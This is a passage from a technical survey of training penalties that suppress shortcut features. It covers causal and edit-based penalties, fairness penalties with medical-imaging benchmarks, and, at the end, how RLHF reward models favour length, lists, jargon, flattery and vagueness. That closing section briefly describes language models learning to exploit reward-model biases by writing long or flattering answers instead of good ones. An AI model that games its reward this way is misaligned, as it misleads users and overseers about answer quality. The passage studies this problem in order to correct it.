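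TEₐ = P(Y = 1 if someone sets a to 1) − P(Y = 1 if someone sets a to 0).

A shortcut has an effect of zero. After estimating the effects, the method trains the network with the penalty

Σₐ average of [f(x) − f(x′) − TEₐ]²,

where x′ is a copy of x with attribute a changed. If the estimate is 0, any change in the prediction is costly. If it is 0.3, the predicted probability should change by 0.3. The L2 penalty with a separate multiplier for each weight is a simplified version for linear models.

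The estimates are least reliable when the shortcut is strongest. The table gives the estimated effects of three shortcuts as their agreement with the label, or with a cause of the label, increases. The true effect is zero for the first two shortcuts, and Kumar and colleagues expect it to be zero for the third.

| Shortcut | 50% agreement | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial text feature with a hidden common cause | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
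| Rotation of a digit | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Race of a tweet's author, for sentiment | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with one core attribute and one shortcut, the estimated effects need not be accurate as long as the core attribute's is larger. But the proof assumes a linear classifier, a fixed representation that keeps the attributes separate, and the simplified penalty. The general formula uses the estimate as the target even when it is wrong, so an estimate of 0.37 for race would train the model to change its predicted probability by 0.37 when race changes.

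In experiments on digits and tweets, the method still gave the smallest change in prediction after an edit to the shortcut. The penalty targets this kind of change, so the result mainly confirms that training worked. Accuracy, averaged over examples where the shortcut matched the label and examples where it did not, was about the same as with ordinary training. The language model GPT-3 wrote the edited copies of the tweets.

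The method has no guarantee when the label causes the input. If a disease causes a rash, covering the rash does not cure the disease, so the rash has no causal effect on the diagnosis. A penalty based on causal effects would then suppress the rash, which is a core feature.

### A causal mask for medical data

*Adaptive-CaRe* raises the same problem. Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, use a causal discovery algorithm to decide which patient measurements a network should rely on. The algorithm, Fast Causal Inference, tests which variables are independent of one another and draws a graph that allows for unmeasured common causes. A measurement j gets the mask value Aⱼ = 1 if the graph has an arrow pointing from it to the outcome, or a two-headed arrow that stands for an unmeasured common cause. All other measurements get 0. The penalty is the average over patients of

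Σⱼ (1 − Aⱼ) · |xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ|.

This is an explanation penalty on input-times-gradient with a mask that comes from an algorithm instead of a person.

The team first tested it on synthetic data whose features were two causes of the outcome, a symptom of it, a shortcut that became random in the test data, and pure noise. The table gives the median F1 score over three random seeds.

| Model | Training data | Test data |
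|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, no regularisation | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Same network with weight decay and early stopping | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Same network with Adaptive-CaRe | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression on the features the mask keeps | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The penalty moved importance towards the two causes and narrowed the gap between training and test scores, but the test score was no better than the plain network's. One reason may be that the penalty also suppressed the symptom. In both the training and test data, the symptom averages +2 for patients with the outcome and −2 for the others, with a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold on the symptom alone would classify 97.7% of patients correctly.

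One test was to predict high blood pressure in 100 simulated patients from ALARM, a standard model of hospital monitoring. With λ = 1, the network gave the most importance to the two true causes, but its F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.70 for the same network with ordinary regularisation. With λ = 0.01, it reached 0.67 by also using other predictors. Bhasker and colleagues also predicted deaths in hospital for 500 real patients and found competitive accuracy. Neither test involved a distribution shift, so the results show how much the penalty reduces predictive performance but not whether it makes predictions more reliable at another hospital.

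### Training on edited inputs

A designer who can edit the shortcut can enforce invariance directly. PEEL, the method that Alavi proposes in the study of Waterbirds with watermarks, trains on edited copies that keep their original labels and adds the consistency penalty

μ · KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′)).

Here x′ is the edited copy, μ is the penalty's strength, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network gives both images the same class probabilities. An edit covers a shortcut if it replaces the shortcut's value with a random one.

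Real data usually contain several shortcuts, and a designer may be able to edit only some of them. Alavi analyses this case in a linear model where the features err independently of one another. A feature that agrees with the label with probability p has the strength

s = log(p / (1 − p)),

so a strength of 1.5 means 82% agreement and a strength of 2 means 88%. After training, the model classifies a group correctly if and only if its margin is positive, where the margin is

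the core feature's strength
+ the strengths of uncovered shortcuts that match the label
− the strengths of uncovered shortcuts that contradict it.

Covered shortcuts drop out of the sum. The rule assumes that the core feature is right. It also holds for a max-margin classifier trained on noiseless data, where each feature's strength is its squared scale.

Take a core feature of strength 1.5 and two shortcuts, a background and a watermark, of strength 2 each:

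| Group | Nothing covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts match the label | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the background contradicts it | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the watermark contradicts it | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both contradict it | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Covering the background raises the worst margin from −2.5 to −0.5. But the group with only a misleading watermark goes from being classified correctly (1.5) to incorrectly (−0.5), because the background had been helping the core feature outweigh the watermark. This is the Whac-a-Mole effect, where suppressing one shortcut makes another more harmful. More coverage never lowers the worst margin, but it can lower the margins of individual groups. Not every shortcut needs an edit. With a core strength of 2.5, covering either shortcut would leave a worst margin of 0.5, so every group would be classified correctly.

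### The effect in image networks

Waterbirds-2S has these two shortcuts. In the training images, the background matches the label 95% of the time and a watermark 90% of the time. The edits are exact, because a program can recombine the birds, scenes and watermarks. Alavi fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with five random seeds:

| Shortcuts covered | Worst-group accuracy | Side effect on another group |
|---|---|---|
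| None | 66.5% | |
| Background | 93.4% | Only the watermark misleads: from 97.3% to 93.5% |
| Watermark | 85.8% | Only the background misleads: from 91.9% to 86.2% |
| Both | 98.2% | |

Both side effects have the sign the rule predicts, but they are small because pretrained networks recognise birds well. In Alavi's harder cat-and-dog test, with four artificial shortcuts and no pretraining, covering all four raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Covering a shortcut lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average when that shortcut had matched the label and another still misled the network. With eight shortcuts, covering four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on groups where only uncovered ones were misleading. Training on some kinds of edit therefore did not teach the network to ignore other shortcuts.

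The additive rule also explains why a common test, counting changed predictions, can miss shortcuts. With eight shortcuts present, changing one rarely changes the predicted class because the other seven outweigh it. This test found no shortcuts in three of five runs. PEEL instead measures how much an edit changes the network's score, and it found all eight.

### Edits that change the label

Automatic editors make mistakes, so PEEL uses another model, a validator, to check that each edit preserved the core feature. A false accept is an edit that changed the core feature but passed this check. For example, the editor might replace a waterbird with a landbird while the picture's label remains "waterbird".

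In the linear model, all groups remain correct as long as the share of false accepts stays below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where p is how often the core feature agrees with the label, R is the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴿ). If p is 0.95 and a shortcut of strength 2 is uncovered, the limit is about 8%. With every shortcut covered, it is 50%. Unequal class sizes lower both limits.

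A network that fits every training example may not tolerate even one false accept. Suppose a landbird is mislabelled "waterbird" and has a watermark that usually appears with waterbirds. The network can fit this example only by giving the watermark more weight than the bird, and it will then misclassify other landbirds with that watermark. In a simulation with noiseless data, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero, though an L2 penalty restored some tolerance to these errors.

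On Waterbirds-2S, Alavi deliberately added false accepts. When only the background was covered, a 5% share of false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, or to 47.2% if training continued until the network fitted all the training data. Covering both shortcuts made the network more tolerant of false accepts.

The consistency penalty made the damage worse. With 10% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it. When an edit swaps the bird, the penalty penalises the network for making different predictions for two different birds, which trains it to ignore the core feature. PEEL therefore audits a sample of the accepted edits of each type. In one test, the candidate edits included one that swapped the bird, and all 50 sampled examples of it were bad. Rejecting this edit gave a worst-group accuracy of 98.2%, compared with 85.6% without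 the audit.

### Exact and generated edits

Few datasets come with exact edits. In another version of PEEL, a vision-language model describes the images that the network gets wrong and those it confidently gets right, and a language model infers suspected shortcuts from the differences. The system then either picks a matching exact edit from a library made for the dataset or has an image generator produce one. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

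| Dataset | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2S | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars (background and a nearby object as shortcuts) | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | None available | 42.8% |
| Spawrious, one background per breed | 55.1% | None available | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, several backgrounds per breed | 34.1% | None available | 46.5% |

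The results with exact edits show what edits could achieve, because the library already contained the right operations. Generated edits helped on five of the six datasets, but on Waterbirds-2S they did worse than group DRO, which used group labels and reached 85.6%. On CelebA, the audit removed the direct edit of gender in one run and left no edits in the other two.

False accepts were not the main cause of the gap. Where exact masks allowed a check, generated edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases. But a validator that checks only whether the bird is intact will also accept an edit that changes nothing, and only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. If the background matches the label in 95% of images and 14% of the images then switch background, it still matches in about 82% of all images.

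A weak validator can also fail to catch the opposite error. Alavi trained a second network to generate edits and used the image-and-text model CLIP to validate them. The network learned to paint over the object, and CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of those edits.

### Editing at prediction time

Edits can also remove a shortcut without retraining. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) edit a text to make one copy for each value of the shortcut, run the language model on every copy and average the predictions. If the edits are exact and the weights in the average do not depend on the text's original shortcut value, the averaged prediction does not depend on it either.

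Their analysis again uses additive log-odds. In one task, the model classified biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals, after fine-tuning on data where 95% of one profession were men and 95% of the other were women. In theory, gender then shifts the log-odds up or down by 2.9. If the rest of a biography justifies a probability of 88%, the model gives 99% for one gender and 28% for the other, which average to 64%. The average ranks biographies in the right order but is too close to 50%. Matton and colleagues therefore also propose weights based on the probability the model assigns to each copy, and a procedure that chooses between these and equal weights.

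They tested the procedure on data with the link reversed and averaged the results over six language models fine-tuned on both the texts and the labels. On biographies, the AUC rose from 0.27 to 0.93, compared with 0.94 after fine-tuning on balanced data. In a second task, the models judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and a user's stated opinion was the shortcut. The AUC rose from 0.06 to 0.73, compared with 0.69 for balanced data. But when the models were fine-tuned only on the labels, the AUC on this task was 0.68 with the procedure and 0.79 with balanced data.

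These tasks suit editing well because a simple rule could replace the user's opinion, and a strong language model, Claude Opus, could change the gender in a biography. The method also multiplies the computation needed for each prediction by the number of shortcut values. Matton and colleagues did not compare it with training on the same edits, so it is unclear from their results whether a designer who can do both should edit before or after training.

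## Fairness penalties

A penalty that makes predictions independent of a shortcut is a fairness penalty when the shortcut is a protected attribute such as race or sex. The causal structure of the data determines which kind of independence to require for a shortcut such as a background or a watermark. For a protected attribute, the designer must also decide which differences between groups are acceptable, and the common definitions of fairness differ on this.

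### Three definitions

Let S be the protected attribute, Y the true label and Ŷ the predicted label, each 0 or 1.

- Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).
- Equalised odds requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.
- Counterfactual fairness requires that each person would have received the same prediction if their protected attribute had been different.

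If 60% of one group and 40% of another repay their loans, a perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity. Many studies use equality of opportunity, a weaker form of equalised odds that equalises only the rate of the error that harms people most.

### Matching averages and matching distributions

Training cannot penalise these rates directly, because a rate counts how many scores exceed a threshold and a count has no useful gradient. Penalties therefore use the network's scores f(x). The simplest is the mean gap,

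|mean of f(x) where S = 0 − mean of f(x) where S = 1|.

Computed over all examples, it approximates demographic parity. Computed separately within each label and added up, it approximates equalised odds.

Counterfactual fairness needs pairs of inputs, x and x′, where x′ is a copy of x with the protected attribute and all its consequences changed. The penalty is the average of [f(x) − f(x′)]². It resembles the consistency penalty on edited images, and its usefulness depends on how accurate the edits are. A program can swap the pronouns in a biography, but nobody knows what a loan applicant's work history would have been had they been of another race. *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* avoids edits in training by penalising causal and spurious features separately, and reports better fairness on sensitive attributes.

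Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, use a correlation instead of a gap:

loss + λ · |Corr(f(x), S)|,

where the correlation covers only examples with a negative label, since they want equal false-positive rates. For two groups, this correlation is zero exactly when the group averages are equal. Equal averages do not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose a system flags items that score above 0.8. Among harmless items, those from group A all score 0.5, while half of those from group B score 0.1 and half score 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, but the system wrongly flags no harmless items from group A and half of those from group B.

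In *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019) therefore replace the correlation with the MMD, which compares the groups' whole distributions of scores. They call the general approach MinDiff. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, an unpenalised network was 84.5% accurate, and its false-positive rates for men and women differed by 0.12. The correlation penalty reduced this difference to 0.02 at best, and doing so lowered accuracy to about 65%, below the roughly 75% achieved by always predicting the lower income. The MMD penalty brought the difference below 0.01 and kept accuracy above 83%.

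Distribution matching needs enough examples from each group in every training batch. According to *Fairness Through Matching* (2025), the error in estimating how one group's scores map onto another's shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a batch of 64 contains about three of its members, so the penalty is mostly noise.

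### One round of adversarial training

Another approach trains a second network, the adversary, to predict the protected attribute from the features. The main network consists of an encoder, which produces the features, and a classifier. The adversary minimises its own loss, while the encoder and classifier minimise

L(label) − λ · L(adversary).

A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets both train in one backward pass. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ on the way back to the encoder. Training the adversary on all examples pushes the encoder towards demographic parity, while training it only on negative examples pushes towards equal false-positive rates.

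For a small example, suppose each tweet has a tone t and a dialect d, both +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The encoder reduces a tweet to one number, h = a·t + b·d, with a = b = 1 at the start. The classifier predicts tone from the sign of h and the adversary predicts dialect from the sign of h. Each multiplies h by its own weight, initially 1, and uses the usual loss on margins. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 1, a round goes as follows:

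1. The forward pass gives h = 2 or −2 when tone and dialect have the same sign and h = 0 otherwise. Both networks are right about the first kind of tweet and undecided about the second.
2. The adversary's weight rises from 1 to 1.12, which lowers its loss. The classifier's weight rises by the same amount.
3. The classifier's loss pushes a up by 0.31 and b down by 0.19, because dialect is noise for this task.
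4. The adversary's loss would push b up by 0.31 and a down by 0.19. The reversal layer flips both signs.
5. The encoder adds the two pushes, so a becomes 1.5 and b becomes 0.5.

The four kinds of tweet now have h = 2, 1, −1 and −2. The adversary uses only the sign of h, which depends only on tone, so it identifies the dialect correctly half the time, no better than guessing. But the dialect is still fully recoverable from h, because values of 2 and −1 belong to one dialect and values of 1 and −2 to the other.

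### Recovering the attribute afterwards

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that networks trained to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user retained information about the writer's race (inferred largely from dialect), gender and age. Each of these protected attributes was balanced against the label, so guessing it would give 50% accuracy.

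After adversarial training, the encoder was frozen and a new network, the attacker, was trained to predict the attribute from the features. In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy on race was 49.0%, which suggests that race had been completely removed from the features. The attacker, which had the same architecture as the adversary, reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on tweets not used in training.

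| Task and attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Larger adversaries, larger values of λ and several adversaries at once helped in some cases, but none removed the attribute completely. In the sentiment task, five adversaries together lowered the attacker's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%. With ten adversaries, the network could no longer learn the task. When 80% of one sentiment class came from one racial group, larger adversaries left more information about race than the standard one did.

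The adversary here had the same architecture as the attacker, so it was not too simple, unlike the adversary in the example with four kinds of tweet. A more likely reason for the attacker's success is that it trains on fixed features, whereas the adversary has to keep adjusting to an encoder that changes at every step. Elazar and Goldberg also found rarer words in the tweets from which attackers consistently identified the author's race. Adversarial training has few chances to correct for such words.

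If the adversary used in training fails to predict the protected attribute, that therefore does not show that training removed the attribute from the features. As with attributions, the score that training optimised is a poor test of the result. To support a claim of removal, several kinds of new attacker must be trained on the frozen features and fail to predict the attribute on new data. Even then, the claim holds only for those kinds of attacker. A successful attack shows that the network represents the attribute, but not that its predictions depend on it.

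### Penalties in Google's production systems

Beutel and colleagues tested an adversary and the correlation penalty on a classifier that Google used to find items breaking a product policy. The system acts against items that score above a threshold, so a false positive harms the user behind the item. Few users had shared their demographic information, so the model could use this information in training but not when making predictions.

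With the original linear model, the false-positive rate for users in one protected group, "Group 1", was 5.3 times that of other users. For "Group 2" the ratio was 2.18. Part of the difference arose because protected users had more borderline items, on which human raters also disagreed. Beutel and colleagues therefore also compared items with similar average ratings. The ratios they give for successive versions of the model start lower, probably because of this adjustment:

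| Model | Group 1's false-positive rate relative to other users |
|---|---|
| Linear | 2.62 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.44 |
| Same network with an adversary | 1.04 |
| Same network with the correlation penalty | 1.05 |

Almost three quarters of the excess disappeared when the team replaced the linear model with a small network, before they added any penalty. They preferred the correlation penalty to the adversary because it was more stable in training.

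Penalising the correlation for both groups at once lowered Group 2's ratio to 1.11 but did not lower its false-positive rate, so the ratio must have improved because the system made more mistakes about everyone else.

Prost and colleagues later compared penalties on two production systems. In a classifier, the false-positive ratio was 5.22 with the correlation penalty and 2.82 with MMD, with no loss on the main task. Even with MMD, the protected group had almost three times as many false positives per harmless item. They do not give the ratio without a penalty. In a recommender system, they measured fairness by how often the model ranked an item the user clicked above one they did not. The correlation penalty reduced the gap between groups of items by 60%, and MMD reduced the remaining gap by 65%. Neither paper names the products, and all the measurements come from the company that runs them.

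### Levelling down

Group 2's result is a mild case of a general problem. Suppose a screening model detects a disease in two groups, A and B, with 100 ill people in each:

| Model | True-positive rate, A | True-positive rate, B | Gap | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a penalty | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 160 |
| With a gap penalty | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 144 |
| Alternative | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 168 |

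The penalty closes the 20-point gap, but 18 of those points come from missing more cases in group A and two from detecting more in group B. The alternative model is better for group B than the penalised model and no worse for group A than the original. A gap penalty still ranks it below the penalised model because the penalty depends only on the difference between the rates.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down when the loss to the better-off group is not needed for the other group's gain. As an alternative, they propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor for every group. In penalty form, this could be

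Σ max(0, r − TPR_g),

summed over groups g, where TPR_g is the true-positive rate and r is the floor. With r = 0.78, the alternative model has a penalty of zero and the levelled-down model has a penalty of 0.12.

Image classifiers seem especially prone to the problem. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) summarises *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) as finding that high-capacity image networks typically reached group fairness by doing worse on the advantaged group, and that practical implementations often made both groups worse off. No comparable estimate exists for penalties in general, partly because many studies report only the gap and the average accuracy. In the screening example, these would be a gap of zero and a modest fall in accuracy, which looks like an ordinary trade-off.

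Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down is rarely justifiable. In medicine, a correct diagnosis is valuable in itself, and withholding it from one group does not help another. They add that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and fails to improve the position of disadvantaged groups, which is the usual reason for wanting fairness. They also find that researchers in the field do not carry out the measurement and analysis needed to justify it.

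The case for accepting levelling down depends on the setting. Zong and colleagues consider equality between groups important when resources are scarce, as with places in intensive care. But giving a place to one patient then denies it to another, so one group gains when the other loses, which is not levelling down in the strict sense. A fall in the true-positive rate can also be less harmful than it looks. If the model found 90% of cases in group A only because it treated membership of A as a sign of disease, it would also have raised many false alarms there, and these would fall too. Someone who values equality for its own sake might accept some loss even without such benefits. For a diagnostic model with no shortage of treatment, though, it is hard to see what the 18 missed patients would gain.

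### What the benchmarks found

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compares fairness penalties in 45,079 experiments, mostly on tabular data and photographs of faces. The methods included penalties on mean gaps and mutual information, adversaries, and HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence closely related to MMD when there are two groups. All of them traded accuracy for fairness. HSIC had the best trade-off overall, especially on tabular data, but did less well on images. This agrees with Prost and colleagues' finding that matching whole distributions works better than matching averages.

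Raising λ reliably reduced unfairness with most methods, but not with adversarial debiasing, which showed no consistent trade-off. On both tabular and image data, fairness varied more than accuracy between runs, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a penalty works.

The effect of a fairness penalty also depends on the dataset. In one census task, predicting whether people had moved home, a model trained without a penalty gave positive predictions to men and women at rates only 0.18 percentage points apart, so there was almost nothing to correct. The gap was 52 points when the task was to predict whether a celebrity is "attractive". The labels in such a task may themselves be biased, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is then a questionable measure of what is lost by enforcing fairness.

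Results on medical images were less encouraging. Zong and colleagues compared eleven algorithms, including ordinary training, on ten datasets and trained more than 7,000 models. Three of the algorithms try to remove the protected attribute from the features by adversarial or similar training. No algorithm was significantly better than ordinary training in the AUC of the worst-off group, the AUC gap between groups or the overall AUC, whether the test data came from the same source as the training data or from elsewhere.

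SWAD ranked highest for both worst-group and overall AUC. It averages the network's weights over many training steps and does not use the protected attribute. Choosing between ordinarily trained models by worst-group AUC instead of overall AUC also made a significant difference, without significantly reducing overall AUC. A designer with group labels for the validation data can therefore improve worst-group performance before adding any penalty.

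The penalties may have had effects that these comparisons did not detect. Real datasets combine several sources of bias, such as wrong labels and small groups, and a penalty may address only one. AUC also misses some changes that fairness penalties make. If a penalty adds a constant to every score in one group, it changes that group's true-positive and false-positive rates at a fixed threshold but leaves the AUC within the group unchanged. A stable AUC therefore does not rule out levelling down. *FairMedFM* (2024) extends the comparison to 20 medical foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for many tasks. It describes research on reducing their unfairness as being at an early stage.

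### From one hospital to another

A model that is fair at the hospital that supplied its training data may not be fair elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, 2024) tested this with 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from Boston. The study covered four tasks (detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no abnormality) and four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race). For each combination of task and attribute, they trained models using six algorithms, each with twelve settings and three random seeds. They then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

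They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the error most likely to delay treatment. For a disease this is the false-negative rate, and for "no abnormality" it is the false-positive rate. After ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 reached 30 percentage points. Some gaps remained when the team balanced the test data, so differences in disease prevalence were not their only cause.

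To measure how much each network's features revealed about a patient's group, they froze the network and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from those features. Elazar and Goldberg recommend this kind of separate attacker, although a linear one can miss information, as in the example with four kinds of tweet. Models whose features revealed more also had larger fairness gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases reported.

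The corrections reduced fairness gaps on new images from Boston. For enlarged hearts, group DRO and DANN, an adversarial method with gradient reversal, closed a 20-point gap between age groups while the AUC stayed about the same. This is consistent with MEDFAIR's negative result, because error rates at a threshold can become equal without any change in the AUC gap. The fairest models had other drawbacks. For "no abnormality", models with smaller fairness gaps showed larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

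Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC at other hospitals in all 16 combinations of task and attribute, but fairness often did not carry over. The correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, where fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations had a negative correlation, and three more had a positive one below 0.5.

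A gap can open because the move affects one group more than another:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate).

One model trained on Californian X-rays to recognise healthy patients had almost equal false-positive rates for women and men. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap of 3.2 points that no penalty computed on the Californian data could have detected.

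Yang and colleagues then asked which model a hospital should choose if it has only the original data. They kept the models whose AUC was close to that of the best ordinary model, applied eight selection rules, and compared each choice with the fairest available model in 42 external settings. Picking the model whose features revealed the least about the protected attribute led to smaller fairness gaps elsewhere than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the algorithms, DANN had the smallest average gap. Removing information about the attribute can therefore help even when the removal is incomplete, as it was in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments.

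The reported p-values for these comparisons, as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the certainty. A rank test on 42 settings cannot produce values that small, so they presumably come from treating 1,000 resamplings of the same results as separate data. The settings also share some images and models. The ranking is a reasonable guide for chest X-rays, but a hospital would still have to measure error rates for its own patients. Less encoding is not always better. Yang and colleagues note that sex is a causal factor in breast cancer, so a model for that disease should rely on sex only as much as sex truly affects the disease, and no less.

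### Calibrating groups to the same prevalence

Ordinary training tends to calibrate each group to its own prevalence, the share of its members who have the disease. If the prevalences differ, a model calibrated this way cannot also have equal error rates, in the sense of equal average scores across groups for ill patients and for healthy patients, except in degenerate cases. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that shortcuts also cause harm through this group-specific calibration, and propose calibrating every group to the same prevalence.

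Their example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In their training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. With equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the prevalence is 75% among those with a drain and 25% among those without. In log-odds, that adds 1.1 to the score of everyone with a drain and subtracts 1.1 from everyone else's. Suppose the rest of the image contributes log-odds of −0.8 for a healthy patient with a drain and +0.8 for an ill patient without one. The model then gives the healthy patient a 57% probability of a collapsed lung and the ill patient 43%. Recalibrating both groups to a prevalence of 50% removes these shifts and gives 31% and 69%, so the ill patient correctly has the higher probability.

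Kina and Petersen do this either after training, by fitting a separate correction for each group on weighted validation data, or during training with the penalty

½ · σ(average scores of ill patients in each group) + ½ · σ(average scores of healthy patients in each group),

where σ is the standard deviation across groups. With two groups, this is the mean-gap penalty for equalised odds with a different scale. One version keeps a record of scores for the whole training set, because a small batch may contain no healthy patients with a drain.

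The table gives separate AUCs for patients whose drain status matches their diagnosis and those whose drain status is misleading. The team trained all of DenseNet, an image network. They kept the foundation models MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight frozen and trained only a small classifier on top.

| Network | Method | AUC, drain matches | AUC, drain misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.23 |
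| DenseNet | Recalibration | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | Ordinary training | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| MedSigLIP | Recalibration | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MedSigLIP | Penalty | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| MedImageInsight | Ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| MedImageInsight | Recalibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| MedImageInsight | Penalty | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The DenseNet result shows that the network had learned signs of the disease as well as the drain, much as networks trained on Waterbirds learn both bird and background. Its features did not need to change. On the foundation models, both methods did better on patients with a misleading drain than on the others. This suggests that the methods overcorrected, so that a drain now counts as evidence against a collapsed lung.

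The test set had only 100 images, and the variation between training runs does not capture the uncertainty from so small a sample. Most drain labels for the data in the table came from another classifier, although the team kept only that classifier's most confident predictions. Recalibration also requires each patient's group at prediction time, whereas the penalty requires it only in training. Recalibration is feasible when the groups are patients with and without a chest drain, but Google's classifier could not have used it, and adjusting scores by race may be unacceptable even where the data exist.

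Equalising prevalence is appropriate only if the difference between groups is a shortcut. If a disease is more common among older patients at every hospital, removing that difference makes the predicted risks too low for the old and too high for the young.

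## Penalties that shape what language models learn in fine-tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples that show how it should answer. Those examples can contain shortcuts too. If people usually prefer the longer of two answers, the model can learn to write long answers instead of good ones. If every example contains bad legal advice, the model can learn to be harmful in general.

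### Reward models and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns from their choices to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Its loss on one pair is

−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the usual classification loss, with the difference between the two scores as the margin, so a reward model can come to rely on easy features for the same reasons as an image classifier. The language model then trains to maximise

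average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage, and β is the penalty's strength. The KL term is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers that the model writes. It grows when the model often writes answers that the reference model would rarely write.

This objective has a known solution, which Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use as their starting point:

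π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Suppose the reference model writes 10% of its answers as lists, and the reward model gives lists an extra 0.5 although they are no better than other answers. Training with a KL penalty of weight β then multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.5/β). The share of lists rises to 23% if β is 0.5 and to 94% if β is 0.1. A larger β limits this shortcut, but it limits real improvements just as much, because the penalty does not depend on why an answer has a high reward.

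### Cues that reward models favour

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a widely used preference dataset, people chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list. They chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

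For a controlled test, the team had a language model rewrite answers to add one cue while keeping the rest the same. The model then rewrote them again without the cue, so that both versions had been rewritten. Reward models trained on this dataset disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 39.4% of these pairs. On average, the presence of a cue correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Some of the disagreement is noise, because any model will disagree with the majority about half the time on pairs where people have no real preference.

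Reward models and people disagreed in more than 50% of cases for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. A penalty that stopped a reward model from favouring lists could therefore move it away from human preferences.

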